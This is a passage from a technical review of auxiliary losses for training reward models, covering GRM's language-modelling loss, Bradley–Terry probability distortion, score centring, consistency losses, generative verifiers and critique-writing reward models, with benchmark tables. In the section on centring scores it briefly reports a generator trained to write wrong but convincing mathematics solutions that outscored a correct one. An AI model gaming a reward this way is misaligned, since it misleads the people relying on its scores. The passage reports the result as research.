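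They also compared GRM with three established ways of making reward models more robust. The first adds a margin to the loss, as in Llama 2, and sets its size from the ratings in the dataset. The second, label smoothing, treats every label as having a 10% chance of being wrong, so the loss is lowest at a preference probability of 0.9 (a score difference of 2.2) and doesn't keep pushing the scores further apart. The third is an ensemble that averages the scores of three reward models trained with different random seeds.

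| Method (Gemma-2B) | Familiar, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Familiar, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| With label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
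| GRM, DPO | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without original model | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, language modelling | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the language-modelling loss raised accuracy by 1.1 points on familiar data, 2.2 on MT-Bench and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, where it removed about a quarter of the errors. On both unfamiliar sets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was more accurate than the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. Among the other methods, margins and label smoothing had mixed effects, and only the ensemble improved every result. GRM beat the ensemble in five of the six comparisons and needed one model instead of three.

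The table has one figure per method and no margins of error, and HHH-Alignment is a small test set. Some results suggest that differences of about two points on it may be noise. For example, a reward model with a frozen backbone scored 66.4 after training on 400,000 pairs but 68.8 after only 8,000. The gains of 6.4 and 8.4 points are much larger, but the ranking of the three GRM versions at 400,000 pairs is weak evidence of which is best.

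There is also a difference in design that makes this less than a pure ablation. The ordinary reward models had a linear head, whereas GRM's default head has two layers with 1,024 units between them. Some of the improvement in the table could come from the larger head. Yang and colleagues also trained GRM with a linear head, and tested that version on RewardBench, a benchmark with pairs in four categories. These are the results for Mistral-7B with 40,000 training pairs:

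| Method (Mistral-7B) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 89.7 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 57.9 | 68.2 |
| With margin | 89.7 | 47.1 | 70.7 | 43.6 | 62.8 |
| With label smoothing | 94.1 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 89.6 | 50.2 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| GRM, language modelling, linear head | 96.7 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 82.5 | 78.3 |

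Adding the language-modelling loss raised the average from 68.2 to 78.3 with the same type of head, so the loss can help a great deal without a larger head. About 60% of that rise came from the reasoning category, where accuracy went up by 24.6 points. Label smoothing, which involves no text prediction, raised reasoning accuracy by 21.8 points. The reward model with a margin scored 43.6 on reasoning, worse than guessing, so it must have given higher scores to some feature that was more common in the wrong answers. It seems that the ordinary reward model learned a shortcut from the 40,000 pairs that hurts it on reasoning, and that more than one method can prevent this. GRM also improved safety, whereas label smoothing lost 7.2 points there.

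With 400,000 pairs, the gain for Mistral-7B shrank to 3.2 points, from 76.3 to 79.5. For Gemma-2B with a linear head, the gain was 5.0 points with 40,000 pairs and 3.3 with 400,000. With 400,000 pairs, the Gemma-2B ensemble averaged 71.0, slightly above GRM with its default head (70.8) and slightly below GRM with a linear one (71.5), so GRM doesn't always beat an ensemble by a meaningful amount. One version of GRM, which used a linear head and the DPO loss without the original model, lowered Gemma-2B's score from 64.5 to 61.7 with 40,000 pairs.

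The largest model Yang and colleagues trained was Llama-3-8B. They updated all its weights, without LoRA, on one of the largest public preference datasets. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench overall and 92.3 on reasoning, compared with 84.7 and 86.4 for a public reward model built from the same base model and data. This suggests the method may also help with larger models and datasets, but the comparison model came from a separate training run, so other settings may have differed as well.

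### Which second loss, and how much of it

Yang and colleagues ran several further tests with Gemma-2B that help show where the improvement comes from. In one, the network predicted text from web pages, scientific papers and books instead of the preferred answers. In another, it predicted no text, and the second loss rewarded high scores for the preferred answers. They also replaced GRM's unusual form of the language-modelling loss with the plain form and tried it at two weights.

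| Second loss | Familiar, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Familiar, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Preferred answers, default form | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Preferred answers, plain loss, α = 0.001 | 73.3 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 72.0 |
| Preferred answers, plain loss, α = 0.005 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 72.8 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 72.8 |
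| Unrelated text | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| High scores for preferred answers | 71.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 |

Unrelated text worked about as well as the preferred answers when there were 400,000 pairs. Such text contains no information about how a good answer looks, so the reward model can't have improved mainly by learning to imitate good answers. Keeping the hidden states useful for text prediction seems to be enough, as the theory of feature distortion would suggest. With 40,000 pairs, unrelated text gave only half the benefit on HHH-Alignment, so there the preferred answers may have contributed something more. (The researchers matched the amount of unrelated text to the number of pairs, so this version also had less text to learn from.)

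The loss that rewarded high scores had little effect, although it comes from the same adversarial argument as GRM. If GRM worked because it defends against an adversary, we might expect a loss that acts directly on the scores to help at least as much. But this loss leaves out the log Z(x) term, which takes a lot of compute, so the result isn't a fair test of the full argument.

The results depend heavily on the weight given to the added loss. When Yang and colleagues raised α from 0.001 to 0.005 in the plain loss, the gain on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs fell from 10.4 points to 2.1. With the default form, weights between 0 and 0.1 helped, but 0.1 was too high for the best results on unfamiliar data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRM as a baseline on Gemma-2B in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They acknowledge that it outperformed earlier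 methods but argue that scoring and generating text are conflicting objectives, which made training unstable and sensitive to the weight.

Training on text that is wrong for its example can reduce accuracy. *Joint Reward Modeling* reports two comparisons for its image-scoring model, with the same preference data and network design. When the language head learned to write short descriptions of the images, accuracy on a benchmark of image edits rose from 79.2% to 82.3%. When it learned critiques that had been shuffled so that each belonged to another example, accuracy fell to 68.3%. This is compatible with the good results from unrelated text, because a page from a book makes no claim about the answer being scored, whereas a shuffled critique trains the network to describe faults that aren't there. The weight on the language loss was also far higher than in GRM.

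### What the preference loss does to probabilities

If text prediction protects something, preference training without it should do observable damage. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, measured such damage in a case where they knew the exact probabilities. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads a description of a robot about to push a cube and gives a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube falling off the table. They got the true probabilities by simulating each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

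The model started out accurate. Its estimate of the total probability of a dangerous outcome was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The researchers then continued its training with comparisons. A judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened in the simulation, and the loss was

−log( p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser)) ),

which is the preference loss with the logarithm of the model's probability as the score. After this training, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 simulations of the push in question. Before it, the figure was 0.8 points.

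A simplified example shows why. Suppose the cube stops on the left in 60% of cases, on the right in 40%, and never in the middle. "Middle" is closer to the truth than "left" whenever the cube stops on the right, so it wins 40% of those comparisons. It is closer than "right" whenever the cube stops on the left, so it wins 60% of those. If all three pairs come up equally often, the loss is lowest when the model gives 42.7% to left, 32.5% to middle and 24.8% to right. The model gives an outcome that never happens a higher probability than one that happens 40% of the time, because the loss depends on how often each outcome wins comparisons rather than how often it occurs.

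More data doesn't solve this. The shift was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation and settled at around 40 with 64 or more, close to the level Shi and colleagues had predicted from the loss alone. The misplaced probability stayed below one point when they trained on the same comparisons with a loss that took the judge's rule into account, and also when they trained on the outcomes themselves, which is ordinary text prediction. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, but when the researchers removed them and repeated the training, the shift was still about 29 points larger than with the loss that took the judge's rule into account.

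The model's probabilities worsened more than its ranking of situations by risk. Its most likely outcome matched the true one in about 94% of situations, down from 95%. But with a fixed limit on acceptable danger, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new limit removed most of that increase, because the ranking was still roughly right.

This distortion differs from the one Kumar and colleagues described, which concerns hidden states. Shi and colleagues applied the preference loss directly to a language model's probabilities, while most reward models have a separate head whose scores don't need to match any frequencies. They also didn't test combining the preference loss with a language-modelling loss. Their result shows that preference training can ruin a network's probabilities even when the network still ranks well, so accuracy on pairs is a poor indicator of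 whether a reward model could still serve as a generator.

It also complicates the explanation of GRM. Shi and colleagues' loss is the same as GRM's DPO loss without the original model, except that the constant β is 1 instead of 0.1. This loss doesn't keep the text probabilities accurate, yet with 400,000 pairs it improved GRM's scores as much as language modelling did. The reward head may therefore benefit from any second task that uses the next-token layer, even one that doesn't preserve the model's ability to predict text. With 40,000 pairs, however, language modelling scored higher on both unfamiliar sets.

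### A case where text prediction lowered accuracy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) got a less favorable result in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They wanted reward models that fit the preferences of a particular field without forgetting general ones. They asked ChatGPT to answer 13,000 questions in the style of a researcher, a business manager, a talk-show host and a poet, and for each field they treated the answer in that field's style as the preferred one. They first trained LLaMA-7B on general preference data, such as human comparisons of how helpful or harmless two answers are, and then on the preferences of one field, with a single pass through the data at each stage.

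Adding a language-modelling loss to the general training stage lowered accuracy on all the test sets, and a weight of 1 lowered it more than a weight of 0.1. But models trained with the added loss kept more of their general accuracy during later training on one field, though they were slightly less accurate in that field.

Adding the loss to the second stage instead worked better. With a weight of 1, the reward models kept their general accuracy but learned the new preferences noticeably less well. With a weight of 0.1, they kept much more of their general accuracy than without the loss, and their average accuracy in the four fields barely changed, from 83.07% to 82.90%. Accuracy rose slightly for the researcher's style and fell slightly for the other three.

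Cheng and colleagues also tried text prediction before any reward training, by starting from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to reproduce 52,000 answers from a GPT-3 model. After training on helpfulness and harmlessness and then on one field, the Alpaca-based reward models averaged 80.35%, compared with 83.07% for the LLaMA-based ones. Early in training, though, the Alpaca-based models did better on two general datasets that they hadn't trained on. The researchers suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to its 52,000 answers. As in the experiment by Askell and colleagues, a separate stage of text prediction brought no lasting benefit.

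### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree partly over which data count as unfamiliar. Once a reward model is being trained on a poet's preferences, pairs about harmlessness no longer resemble its training data. The language-modelling loss improved results on those pairs in Cheng and colleagues' study, and on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench in Yang and colleagues' study. On the data the models were currently learning, a low weight on this loss had little effect in either study: Gemma-2B gained 1.1 points with 400,000 pairs, and LLaMA-7B dropped 0.17. The drop in accuracy during the general stage is harder to explain.

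The weight on the language-modelling loss may explain the lower accuracy. In GRM's default settings, each token's log-probability counts about 0.001 times as much as the preference loss. The formula that Cheng and colleagues give also sums the loss over all tokens, but multiplies it by 0.1 or 1, which is 100 or 1,000 times GRM's weight. GRM's results on unfamiliar data already get worse at ten times its default weight, so this difference would be more than enough to explain the lower accuracy. However, common training software averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it. If Cheng and colleagues used an average, their weights for a 300-token text would correspond to roughly 0.0003 and 0.003, one below GRM's default and one above it, and the smaller weight would not explain the lower accuracy.

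A high weight on the language-modelling loss isn't always harmful. Cobbe and colleagues weighted it equally with the correctness loss and saw an improvement. Their verifier predicted correctness after every token, so both losses had the same number of terms, whereas an ordinary reward model has one comparison alongside hundreds of token predictions.

The amount of overfitting may also matter. Cheng and colleagues trained for one pass at a low learning rate, which gives a reward model little opportunity to memorize its data. Yang and colleagues trained for two passes at ten times that rate, although they used LoRA, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Cobbe and colleagues made only one pass, but their data included 100 solutions to each problem, so their verifier could easily memorize the final answer. If the language-modelling loss works mainly by preventing overfitting, it should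 help in the last two cases and could merely interfere with learning the reward in the first.

On that view it should also help most when data are scarce. The improvements for Gemma-2B fit this only partly:

| Training pairs | Gain on familiar data | Gain on HHH-Alignment | Gain on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 40,000 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| 400,000 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

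The gain on familiar data shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but on unfamiliar data it is about the same with 8,000 pairs as with 400,000. A larger dataset of the same kind makes memorization harder, but it still doesn't contain the kinds of prompts and answers in the unfamiliar tests. The result with 8,000 pairs is also relevant to feature distortion, because a frozen backbone did better than ordinary training on HHH-Alignment with that amount of data. GRM, which does train the backbone, beat the frozen model by 3.1 points, so it avoided the apparent damage and kept the benefits of training.

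More recent work has moved towards reward models that give their judgements as text. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on Unified-Feedback. One outputs a scalar score, and the other reads two answers and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. The scalar model was more accurate on pairs similar to the training data, and the token-predicting model was more accurate on RewardBench. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it matches the pattern in GRM, where staying close to text prediction helps mostly on unfamiliar data.

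Wang and colleagues then added a first stage in which the model learns to write both answers to a prompt, without being told which is better. The resulting model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, beat an ordinary model of the "A" or "B" type by 5.1 points on RewardBench and a scalar model by 11.0. This may not contradict the finding that text prediction in a stage of its own achieves nothing, because the 5.1 points also include the effect of label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues describe as critical to their method. Their first stage also differs from that of Askell and colleagues, because the model writes two competing answers in a row and may learn something about how answers to the same prompt vary.

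The type of text probably matters in such models too. *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which trains a model that writes its verdicts, removed different parts of the training data in turn. General instruction data, which teach a model to answer ordinary requests, mainly preserved the model's general abilities and made little difference to its judging. Cheng and colleagues had found much the same with a scalar reward head, where text prediction preserved the model's existing abilities but didn't make it better at the new task.

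## Experiments that add labels, score constraints or written judgements

Unlike text prediction, some auxiliary losses use extra labels, an assumption about how scores should behave, or written critiques to give the reward model further guidance on how to score. Their results are harder to interpret because the improved model has often learned from more data than the ordinary one or uses more computation per score.

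### Labels for single answers

Raters can label individual answers as well as compare them. When DeepMind developed Sparrow, a dialogue agent from 2022 that could quote evidence from the web, raters also marked whether the claims in an answer were plausible and had support in the evidence. The developers trained the preference reward model to predict this mark as well. Such a loss has the form

L = L_pref + λ · L_label,

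where L_label is −log q if the answer has the label and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, and q is the network's predicted probability of the label. The label supplies part of the reason behind a preference, which the pair alone doesn't record.

Meta tested such a loss for Llama 2 (2023), using labels for whether an answer is safe. Average accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but recall, the share of unsafe answers that the reward model flags, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

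The two measures react so differently because recall depends on a fixed threshold. An answer counts as flagged if its score is below zero, which means that σ(r) is below 0.5. The preference loss doesn't determine where zero lies. In this invented example, the safe answer leads by 2 in both rows, and the safety loss uses q = σ(r) as the probability that an answer is safe:

| Score of safe answer | Score of unsafe answer | Preference loss | Safety loss for both answers | Unsafe answer flagged |
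|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 3.06 | No |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | Yes |

Accuracy and preference loss are the same in both rows, and only the safety loss is lower in the second. Safety labels also can't help rank two unsafe answers. For such a pair, the preference loss raises the score of the less harmful answer, which can push that score above the threshold.

Recall alone can mislead. Subtracting a constant from every score would also raise recall, but it would flag more safe answers too. The small rise in accuracy is therefore a better estimate of how much the reward model's judgement improved. The jump in recall mainly shows that the model's scores became usable with a fixed threshold.

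### Centring the scores

Developers can also fix the level of the scores without extra labels. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions with the loss

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + λ · (r_w + r_l)²,

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l that of the rejected one. The added term is zero when the two scores lie equally far above and below zero. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 have a sum of 201.6, which gives a penalty of about 40,600 · λ. Scores of 0.4 and −0.4 have the same preference loss and no penalty.

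The centring term depends only on the sum of the scores and the preference loss only on their difference, so within a pair either can be reduced without increasing the other. A penalty on large scores, r_w² + r_l², would also shrink the margin between the answers, because it equals ½[(r_w + r_l)² + (r_w − r_l)²].

The InstructGPT team solved part of the same problem by adding a constant to all scores after training. But the preference loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it leaves the level of the scores free for each prompt separately. A reward model could score the answers to one prompt around 50 and those to another around −20 and still rank every pair correctly, and adding the same constant to all scores would not close that gap. Di and colleagues needed comparable levels because they used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. They clipped the scores to between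 −3.5 and 3.5, rounded them to one of 11 values and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. Without a common level, clipping could have given every answer to some prompts the same reward.

Di and colleagues' reward model ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly, but this figure doesn't depend on the level of the scores. They also attribute the clear separation between the scores of good and bad answers to the centring term. That is plausible, since varying levels would make the two groups overlap, but the preference loss also pushes them apart. A comparison with an uncentred model is needed to show how much the term contributes.

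Centring suits these data because every pair contains one right and one wrong solution. If both answers in a pair were unsafe, centring would push the better one's score above zero, whereas Llama 2's safety loss would push it below zero. The scores could still be exploited despite the high accuracy. After the researchers trained another model to write wrong but convincing solutions, one of these scored 3.34, while a correct solution to the same problem scored 3.21.

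### Using a generator's probabilities to constrain scores

A reward head can compute a score after every token, but the ordinary preference loss uses only the last one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, added a loss that covers the scores along the way. They treat the score of an unfinished answer as the probability that it will turn out well. This probability must equal the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by how likely the generator is to write each one:

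r(before the token) = p · r(after the token) + (1 − p) · r(average over the alternatives),

where p is the probability of the token that the generator actually wrote. Because every r lies between 0 and 1, writing the token can change the score by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.95 can move the score by no more than 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.1 can move it by up to 0.9. If an answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure, here is a detailed guide", for example, the dangerous continuation is already likely, and the score should already be low.

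To turn this into a loss, Zhou and colleagues first convert each score to a number between 0 and 1. They subtract the average of all the scores along the other answer in the pair and apply the sigmoid. If r̂_k is the result after k tokens and p_k the probability of token k, each neighbouring pair of positions in the preferred answer contributes

−p_k · [ r̂_k · log r̂_(k−1) + r̂_(k−1) · log r̂_k ].

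For the rejected answer, 1 − r̂ replaces r̂. The factors in front of the logarithms act as fixed weights, so training changes only the values inside the logarithms. Suppose r̂ is 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it. With p_k = 0.9, the contribution is 0.60. Five sixths of it comes from the lower value, so training pushes that value up more strongly. With p_k = 0.1, the contribution is 0.07.

The full objective is

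L = (1 − α) · L_pref + α · L_consistency, with α = 0.1.

Besides encouraging consistency, this loss raises the scores at every position in the preferred answer and lowers them throughout the rejected one, because each term falls as r̂ approaches 1. In this way, it resembles the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, which predicted correctness after every token and overfitted less.

Zhou and colleagues added their loss to GRM, the method of Yang and colleagues that already includes text prediction on preferred answers. Comparing the result with plain GRM therefore isolates the new loss. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench for Gemma-2B-it:

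| Training pairs | GRM | GRM with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| 10,000 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| 40,000 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 400,000 | 73.2 | 75.7 |

The paper also lists results for four reward models trained on 400,000 pairs without text prediction, but these figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues published for Mistral-7B with 40,000 pairs. The figures seem to be a copying error and can't serve as a baseline.

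Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the loss, using 40,000 pairs:

| Version | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| No consistency loss (GRM) | 73.0 |
| Weights from generator probabilities only | 73.5 |
| Weights from neighbouring scores only | 75.2 |
| Both | 75.8 |

The generator's probabilities, which motivate the method, account for only 0.6 points of the 2.8-point gain. Most of the gain comes from weighting each position by its neighbour's score. This gives more weight to positions where the model already favours the right label, and less to the opening words of an answer, which may be weak evidence of its quality. Penalizing the absolute difference between neighbouring scores, the most direct way to make them consistent, gave only 73.3.

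The loss made the intermediate scores more useful, but with Llama-3-8B it raised accuracy only from 86.3 to 86.8 when the researchers used the score after the last token. They also tried a weighted sum of all the scores, in which each step back from the end multiplies the weight by a constant d. Computing this sum needs no extra pass through the network.

| d | GRM | GRM with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
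| 0 (last token only) | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
| 0.7 | 84.5 | 88.6 |
| 0.9 | 76.0 | 86.9 |

In a further test, the probabilities came from the same model that wrote the training answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting reward model picked a correct solution from several written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct 48.6% of the time on average, compared with 46.7% for GRM. The test covered only 500 mathematics problems, so this difference is weak evidence.

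The standard method needs a separate generator, and each training step takes about 17% longer. Zhou and colleagues also tried a design that needs less compute, in which the generator and the reward model share a backbone but have separate linear heads. They kept the generator head's text-prediction loss from changing the backbone. This design was as accurate as the one with a separate generator for 4,000 pairs (both 61.3) and almost the same for 10,000 (64.4 versus 64.3). For 40,000 pairs, its accuracy was 74.7, lower than both the 75.8 with a separate generator and the 75.2 without any generator probabilities.

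This design only weakly links a network's scores to its own generation probabilities. The probabilities determine only how strongly each pair of neighbouring scores counts in the loss. The loss doesn't require high scores for answers the network is likely to write, so the network, acting as validator, could reject most of the answers it generates and still satisfy the loss.

### Learning to solve and to verify

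Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used no reward head at all. Their verifier reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". It is therefore a validator in the strict sense. The researchers also trained it to write correct solutions, with the combined loss

L = L_verdict + λ · L_solution.

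Both parts are ordinary language-modelling losses, one on the verdict and the other on the solution. The default λ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for two puzzles, sorting words and joining the last letters of words.

Setting λ to zero gives a clean comparison because the architecture and the computation per score stay the same. The solutions also add no new texts, since they come from the set that the verifier already learns to accept. Training on solutions improved verification on all three tasks, although only a chart shows by how much. Too much weight on solutions made verification worse, as in the experiments with GRM.

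Learning to verify also helped with writing solutions. A model trained on both tasks wrote at least one correct solution in a fixed number of attempts more often than a model trained on solutions alone. This result comes closer than any other in these experiments to showing that writing and judging support each other in one network. But both abilities can improve without the model's judgements agreeing more often with what it writes, and in the mathematics tests the verifiers judged solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro rather than their own.

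With a one-word verdict, the generative verifier matched or slightly outperformed an ordinary one that gives a numerical score. The paper's large gains come mostly from a second version, which Zhang and colleagues trained to write out its reasoning before the verdict. They averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 such critiques. On GSM8K, using this verifier to choose among 16 solutions raised the share of problems solved from 73% without selection to 93.4%, though any decent verifier would achieve much of that increase. The results on harder mathematics questions give a clearer comparison. All verifiers in that test had trained only on grade-school problems and chose among 32 solutions.

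| Subject | No selection | Ordinary verifier | Verifier with 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The critiques improve on an ordinary verifier by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Averaging can't explain the whole gain, because a single critique could already beat the ordinary verifier on college mathematics. The training data probably helped too. Gemini 1.0 Pro was given a solution with the right final answer when it wrote the training critiques, so they contained information about where an error lay, while the ordinary verifier learned only from right-or-wrong labels.

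### Learning to write answers before comparing them

The GRAM model of Wang and colleagues, which names the better of two answers, first learns to write both answers, y_a and y_b, to a prompt x. The loss in this first stage is

−log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a).

Wang and colleagues' results for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B separate the effect of this stage from that of label smoothing. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench:

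| | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| With the first stage | 82.1 | 83.6 |

The first stage adds about 3.3 points with or without label smoothing, and smoothing adds about 1.5. With the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the first stage lowered the score by 3.9 points. Training the model to write only the first answer lowered it by about half as much, so learning to write a second answer after seeing the first seems to matter too.

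Wang and colleagues describe the first stage as learning from unlabelled data, but in this experiment they used the same 400,000 preference pairs in both stages and ignored the labels in the first. The gain therefore can't come from new answers, though it may come partly from an extra pass over the same ones. A stricter control would train on the preference labels during that extra pass.

New unlabelled data do help when labels are scarce. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on only 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries. Accuracy was 56.5% without unlabelled data and 67.4% when the model first learned from 100,000 unlabelled pairs unrelated to summaries. It reached 71.6% when those pairs included some summaries and 74.7% when they were all summaries. Unrelated text alone therefore produced about 60% of the largest gain.

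GRAM's lead of 11.0 points over a scalar reward model is harder to attribute. In these tests GRAM reads both answers together, in both orders, and averages the two verdicts, whereas a scalar model scores each answer without seeing the other. When GRAM has to score a single answer, it needs a reference answer for comparison. (Adding text prediction on preferred answers to the scalar model gave mixed results here, with a gain of 3.3 points for the larger Llama model and a loss of 1.6 for the smaller one.)

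### Writing a critique before scoring

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, kept the numerical score but made the model write a critique first. The network has a next-token layer and a reward head. It writes a critique c of answer y, and the head then computes the score r(x, y, c) from the prompt, the answer and the critique. The loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w, c_w) − r(x, y_l, c_l) ) + λ · L_critique,

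where L_critique is the language-modelling loss on the critiques of both answers. Training has three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, the researchers train the whole network with the combined loss on its own critiques.

Reward models that wrote critiques when scoring had higher average accuracy on RewardBench than ordinary reward models of the same size, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. Both kinds learned from the same preference pairs, but the ordinary models were not trained on critiques and wrote nothing when scoring. The gain therefore combines the effects of the critique loss, information from a larger model and extra computation at test time.

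Another experiment by Ankner and colleagues shows that extra data and computation aren't enough. They trained the reward head on the larger model's critiques, but the model still had to use its own critiques at test time. They then used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and measured how often the chosen answer beat one from a stronger model. The version trained on its own critiques beat the ordinary reward model by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 at 70 billion. The version trained on the larger model's critiques scored 3.31 and 1.56 points lower than the version trained on its own, so it did worse than the ordinary reward model at both sizes. A reward head trained on better critiques than it receives at test time apparently relies too heavily on the ones it receives.

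Averaging the score over several critiques of the same answer helped little, raising accuracy on reasoning tasks by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. If test-time computation explains the main gain, it must be the computation in the first critique.

### Critiques during training only

The image-scoring model in *Joint Reward Modeling* avoids this problem of interpretation because it learns from critiques but computes its score without writing any. The next table gives the accuracy of different versions of the model on two benchmarks of image edits. The versions differ only in the text that the language head learned to write.

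| Text for the language head | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques by GPT-5, written without knowing the rating | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-5, written to fit the rating | 85.1% | 69.3% |
| The same critiques, shuffled between examples | 68.3% | 59.2% |

On the first benchmark, neutral descriptions alone produce more than half of the 5.9-point gain. Explaining what is good or bad about an edit adds 1.7 points, and fitting the explanation to the rating adds another 1.1. Fitting to the rating may pass on extra label information, since ratings run from 1 to 4 and a preference shows only which edit is better. The gain still depends on knowledge from GPT-5, which wrote all the texts. But GPT-5 scored only 75.5% as a judge on this benchmark, so the gain doesn't come from simple imitation.

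The weight on the language loss could be much higher than in GRM, whose results on unfamiliar data already got worse at a weight of 0.1. With the loss (1 − α) · L_rank + α · L_LM, accuracy on the first benchmark rose from 79.2% at α = 0 to 83.2% at 0.3 and 85.1% at 0.7, then fell slightly to 84.7% at 0.9. On the second benchmark, 0.9 was the best value tested. One possible reason is that a critique concerns the same qualities that the score should measure, so learning to write it interferes less with learning to score.

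The researchers also examined the hidden states for signs that ranking alone makes them too simple. They calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the hidden states effectively use. It was 46.9 with ranking alone and 91.8 with critiques. They report 78.7 with short descriptions, but the entropy they give for the same hidden states implies about 60. Either value lies between the other two, as does the accuracy with short descriptions. These results fit the idea that preference training narrows the features and that text counteracts this, but a comparison of three models can't show that the wider features caused the better scores.

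### Critiques that disagree with the score

A model that both writes critiques and scores answers can also contradict itself. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, the language head has no influence on the score, so the model could praise an edit and score it low. The researchers tested the connection indirectly. They took edits that an automatic rating had marked as poor, used the language head to describe what was wrong, and had an image model correct the edits based on those descriptions. The reward head scored the corrected images higher on average, by 0.28 for the 254 edits rated below 7 and by 0.43 for the 91 rated below 3. The critiques and scores therefore seem to agree to some extent on average. But a second attempt at a poor edit will often be better even without useful advice, and an average doesn't show how often the critique and score disagree about a particular image.

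The critique-out-loud models connect the critique and the score more closely, because the reward head computes the score from a hidden state that includes the critique. But the preference loss only requires the better answer to score higher, so it doesn't penalize a high score after a damning critique as long as the other answer scores lower.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier gives its verdict as the next word after the critique, which should make contradictions between the two rarer. The critique can still contradict itself. One problem asks what percentage of her working time Carol spent editing a song. The proposed solution correctly adds up 7.5 hours but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 and gets 12%. The verifier's critique called the total incorrect, recalculated it and got 7.5 hours again, then found the real mistake and rightly rejected the solution. Different critiques of one solution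 can also disagree. For a flawed algebra solution, the published critique ends in "No", but the average probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques was 0.44, so many of the others probably accepted it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often models acting as judges make the right choice for bad reasons. The researchers had models choose the better of two answers and explain why, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each explanation with one written by a human. Correct choices came with flawed critiques at a rate of 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a smaller model trained as a judge. Some of these critiques may have given good reasons that the human didn't mention. On mathematics problems, right results with wrong reasoning were extremely rare. Wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right number, whereas a judge that guesses between two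 answers is right half the time.

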